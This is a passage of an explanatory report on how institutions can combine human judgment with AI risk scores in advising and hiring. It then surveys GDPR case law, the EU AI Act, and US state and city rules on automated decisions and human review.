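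The researchers simulated this method by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including one on predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice changed their answer in 34% of these cases, while the second person sided with the AI in 71%.

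The method is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People whose first answer was right rejected the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time, but the second person sided with them only 47% of the time. At those rates, having a colleague settle Ana's 30 disagreements with her model would get about 79 of 100 students right, compared with 76 when Ana considered the model's advice herself.

The main drawback is the extra staff time, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. The method would also suit college advisors less well than recruiters reading applications, because a second advisor who has never met the student doesn't know what the first one learned from talking to her.

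### Choosing which cases people see

An institution can also decide case by case whether to show the score. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes a system in which the professional makes a first decision, after which the system can withhold its recommendation. To predict whether the advice would improve the final decision, the system estimates how likely the professional is to accept it, given the professional's confidence and the system's.

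In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky set out a method that also automates some cases. It requires measuring how often the model gives each probability and how often people decide correctly when they see it. If a calibrated model gives students a 90% chance of staying, treating them all as stayers will be right 90% of the time. If advisors who see that figure are right less often, automating these cases would be more accurate.

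The main condition is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording of the message, the reasons behind the number or which other cases the institution automates.

Suppose a college tests the method on 1,000 old files by asking advisors to predict which students left. The table gives invented results for three risk bands.

| Band | Files | Average predicted risk | Correct if the model decides | Correct if advisors see the average risk |
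|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10% | 450 (90%) | 420 (84%) |
| Middle | 300 | 45% | 165 (55%) | 195 (65%) |
| High | 200 | 80% | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |

The model alone is correct for 775 students, and advisors are correct for 765. If the model is used for the low and high bands and advisors decide the middle band, together they are correct for 805.

The college still has to decide whether to show advisors individual scores in the middle band. Suppose half of these students have a risk of 40% and the other half 50%. If advisors are right 68% of the time when they see 40% and 64% of the time when they see 50%, their overall accuracy in the band is 66%, slightly better than the 65% they achieve when they know only the average. If individual scores lowered their accuracy below 65%, the college should withhold them.

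In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy used the AI's answer when its probability for a statement was below 33% or above 69%, and had people judge the rest after seeing the AI's probability. This policy was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. When people judged the remaining statements without seeing individual probabilities, the figure was 74.7%. The researchers had used data from an earlier group of 1,501 people to predict the accuracy of all five policies they tested, and every prediction was within about two percentage points.

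The main condition did not hold exactly, because statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. As a result, people without the AI's help did better than predicted. Participants' judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, but the problem could be larger in advising, where an advisor and a risk model often use the same grades and attendance records.

With better models, fewer cases go to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access would reduce the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%. Human help would then add only about 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Risk scores may not improve as quickly, because even a better model cannot look up whether Nadia will enrol next term.

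### Should a model decide the clear cases?

Automating clear cases removes human judgment from decisions about people, and a band that is clear on average still contains exceptions. In the example, 50 of the 500 students in the low band will leave, and no advisor will have read their files. A student whose father has just fallen ill may look like everyone else in that band. Automation also raises a question of respect, because a rejected applicant may feel entitled to have a person consider the application, even if that person would be wrong more often than the model.

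Supporters of automation can reply that human review might not help. In the example, advisors make 80 mistakes in the low band, while the model makes 50. People also spend less time on cases that look certain, so they may not review them carefully. Automating those cases would give advisors more time for students whose outcomes are less certain.

That reply is convincing only if the test gave people the information they would have in practice. A test on old files leaves out conversations, so it will underrate advisors who learn a lot from them. The consequences of an automatic decision matter too. A college that automatically offers a call to every high-risk student takes little away from anyone, because students can decline and advisors can still call others, but an employer that automatically rejects low-scoring applicants may deny them any chance to correct a mistake.

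Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer people to make the final decisions, and their method can also find the best policy when this is required. In their experiment, keeping people involved in every decision lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

### Matching the measure to the problem

Most of these measures make people follow a score more often or less often, without making them better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Several therefore reduce one kind of error, either following bad predictions or rejecting good ones, at the risk of increasing the other.

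| Measure | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Unclear | Fell in one experiment that combined it with other steps, rose in another | Takes longer |
| Stating accuracy and confidence | Can reduce it | Can increase it if the tool looks very reliable | Stated confidence must be justified |
| Flags instead of recommendations | May increase it | Reduced the influence of a biased AI | People may ignore correct flags |
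| Bonus for independent answers | May increase it | Reduced outright acceptance | Copied answers or slower work |
| Practice with feedback | May reduce it | May reduce it | No experimental comparison in the 74 studies |
| Second person settles disagreements | Reduces it | Lets more of the AI's mistakes through | Extra staff time |
| Automating clear cases | Removes it in those cases | Nobody can correct the model's mistakes | No human judgment |

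An institution therefore needs to know which error its staff make before it chooses a remedy. Ben, from the earlier example, deferred to the model even when he was right, so he needs a reason to check it, such as a targeted bonus. Slowing Carla down would not help, because she already rejected too many good predictions. Practice with feedback might help her, and so might having a colleague settle her disagreements with the model.

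## Laws on human review and explanation

Several laws impose different duties depending on how much a decision relies on software. The best known is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A 2023 ruling makes it risky for an employer to assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a recruiter approves every rejection.

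### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman known in the case as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that the lenders decided whether to lend.

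In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

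The CJEU wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached it.

The case was about credit, but the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores, as the law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* Suppose Tom's call centre is in the EU, buys its scores from a vendor and rejects 96 of every 100 applicants who score below 5. By the same reasoning, the vendor may have made an automated decision about Tom when it gave him a 4, even though a recruiter later clicked "reject".

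The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if Tom does not object. Even where a contract or consent permits the decision, he can demand human intervention, give his side and contest the result.

The court set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, and an agreement rate like 96% can mislead because recruiters might have rejected many of the same applicants without the score. Suppose the call centre has its recruiters judge similar applicants without seeing their scores. If they reject 90 of every 100 low scorers, the score adds about six rejections, but if they reject 50, it adds about 46. With a difference of six, the employer could argue that its recruiters do not draw strongly on the score, though it would need the trial to prove it. The CJEU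 did not have to examine how much the score changed decisions because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved.

The legal question is simpler if Tom ranks too low for the recruiter to open his file, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision.

### What an explanation must contain

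People subject to these automated decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court explained what that means in a case from Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

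An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores produced by the same rule over about a year. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It held that a complex formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

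The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough if it is inaccurate. A college that attributed Maya's score to her attendance, which its model does not use, would fail this test. The ruling does not settle whether a counterfactual that mentioned only her missed payment would be enough.

A company can no longer refuse access to information outright by calling it a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting it may see. A vendor may therefore still be able to keep its formula from that person. The CJEU held that the authority or court must balance the competing interests case by case, so Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

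### The EU's AI Act

If a recruiter weighs a score against an interview and references, they may not be drawing strongly on it, and Tom may then have no right to an explanation under these GDPR rules. The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. Its list of "high-risk" uses, in Annex III, includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, determines admission to education or evaluates learning. An admissions score would probably qualify, but a dropout score like Nadia's is harder to classify if an advisor only uses it to decide whom to call.

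Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Awareness alone may not prevent this bias, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could fail and still followed its wrong instructions. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

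Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to agentliability-eu's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right applies even when a person was involved in the decision.

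Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include employment and education, according to the National Law Review.

Whether Article 86 applies yet is less certain. It is not in the postponed sections, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed. An employer could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

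The European Union's amendment confirms that the Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, make no significant design changes and keep selling it to private employers without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

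### American rules and lawsuits

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so an employer's duties depend on where it hires. Colorado has the broadest new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act that never took effect. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

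Ogletree Deakins explains that the Colorado law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions in seven areas, including education and employment, and protects both employees and applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts software that only organizes information for a human reviewer, unless it produces a score or prediction that materially influences the outcome, so having a recruiter review a risk score does not by itself exempt it.

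A Colorado employer must tell people that it uses automated decision-making software. If a decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. It must also explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Employers must keep records for at least three years, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang's *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*.

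How many employers the law covers depends on what counts as material influence. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, explains that the software's output must have more than a trivial effect on the decision, and that the state's August draft rules offered both a low and a high threshold for that effect. A second draft followed in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the state to narrow the draft's presumption of material influence and to give employers another year. Its submission, by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but objects that this promise is not binding.

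Rejected applicants cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 employers get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers that use a covered tool must publish a summary of an independent bias audit and notify candidates who live in the city. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one. State auditors reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

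California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their threshold as vastly different from Colorado's. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

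Suppose the score counts for a fifth of the recruiter's decision about Tom, and his interview counts for half. Colorado's law would probably apply, because a fifth is more than trivial. New York's law would not apply, and neither would California's if she really analyses his application. An employer could therefore have to disclose its use of a score in one state but not in another, even though its recruiters work the same way in both.

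Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to apply older laws to the companies that produce the scores. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action open to other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. As in the SCHUFA case, a company that supplies scores may become legally responsible when its customers let its software make the decision.

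In the second suit, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs claim that the scores Eightfold gives applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970 that also covers background checks. If the courts agree, an employer would need an applicant's written permission before getting a score, and have to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors with Eightfold.

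| Law | Reliance needed for it to apply | What must be disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Decision is automated, or the employer draws strongly on the score | Data used and procedure actually applied | The applicant (trade secrets go to an authority or court) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision is based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The applicant, on request |
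| Colorado | Software materially influences the decision | Use of the software, then its role after an adverse decision | The applicant or employee |
| New York City | Score stands alone, outweighs other criteria or overrules them | Audit summary and notice of use | The public and candidates living in the city |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if the Eightfold suit succeeds | Employer uses the score in hiring | Notice beforehand, then a copy of the report before rejection | The applicant |
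| Discrimination law, as in the Workday case | No fixed level | No routine disclosure, but evidence if someone sues | The court and the people suing |

### Explaining a score to the applicant and to the recruiter

None of the disclosures in the table goes to the recruiter or advisor who uses the score. An employer could send every rejected applicant a lawful explanation while its recruiters still saw only a number out of 10.

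The person being scored and the professional using the score need different things from an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let the person respond to the decision and contest it. Maya needs to know that the college's model counted a missed payment so that she can reply that the college's own aid office paid late. Her advisor needs to know about the missed payment to avoid counting it twice, and also needs to know how often such scores are wrong. The advisor needs both facts before making a decision, whereas most people receive an explanation only after a decision has gone against them.

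Experiments on whether explanations make professionals more accurate therefore provide little evidence about whether explanations help the people being scored. To find out, researchers would have to test whether applicants who receive an explanation find more errors and get more of them corrected. CK, for example, had grounds to challenge her refusal because the information she received contradicted it. A polished but false explanation could instead persuade an applicant that there was nothing to contest.

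A recruiter has no right to an explanation under Article 22, because the right belongs to the person scored. The AI Act will require developers to give employers instructions for interpreting a high-risk system. 葉 reports that developers in Colorado must describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data. This information is about the tool in general, so an employer that wants its recruiters to see the reasons for each score will have to ask for them in its vendor contract.

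### Is a human reviewer a safeguard?

All these laws except the discrimination and credit reporting statutes require human review, let people request it, or apply more lightly when a person is really involved. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that such rules fall short because people absorb a tool's bias without noticing, as participants did in their experiment on biased hiring recommendations. In a 2022 critique that Wang and colleagues cite, Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make a faulty tool look acceptable and shift the blame to the person who was supposed to check it.

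Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. It gives a rejected applicant someone to appeal to, makes someone answerable for the result, and shows the applicant respect.

Wang and colleagues tested how much job seekers value this. They asked 1,919 Americans looking for work to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and what rights applicants had.

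| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Right to human review after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Participants valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate, so this result fits the idea that people value an appeal partly for its own sake. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have doubted that an appeal to a very inaccurate system would work. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort from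 participants.

The experiment also suggests that people may overestimate the protection a human offers. Participants preferred a system in which AI advised a human decision-maker over one in which AI screened applicants first, but only by three points. In the second system, no person would see the applications the AI rejected. An employer could therefore reassure applicants by advertising that "a human makes the final decision", even if that person never saw most of the applications.

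Respect and accountability are good reasons for human review, but they do not justify a review in name only. If a recruiter approves an applicant's file in two seconds, no person has considered it. It is also unfair to hold the recruiter responsible if she had no time to read the file and no authority to change the result.

Review on request, as in Colorado, has an advantage over routine approval because the applicant can add information. Suppose Tom's score is low because he left his last job after two months, and he tells the reviewer that the company had closed. The reviewer now has relevant information that was not available to the model, and overrides are most likely to help in such cases. However, review on request protects only people who ask for it, and applicants who do not suspect a mistake have little reason to ask.

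An employer has to check its results across all applicants to find errors that no one reports. The European Union's 2026 amendment makes this easier by letting organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and they protect the data. But it does not require these checks.
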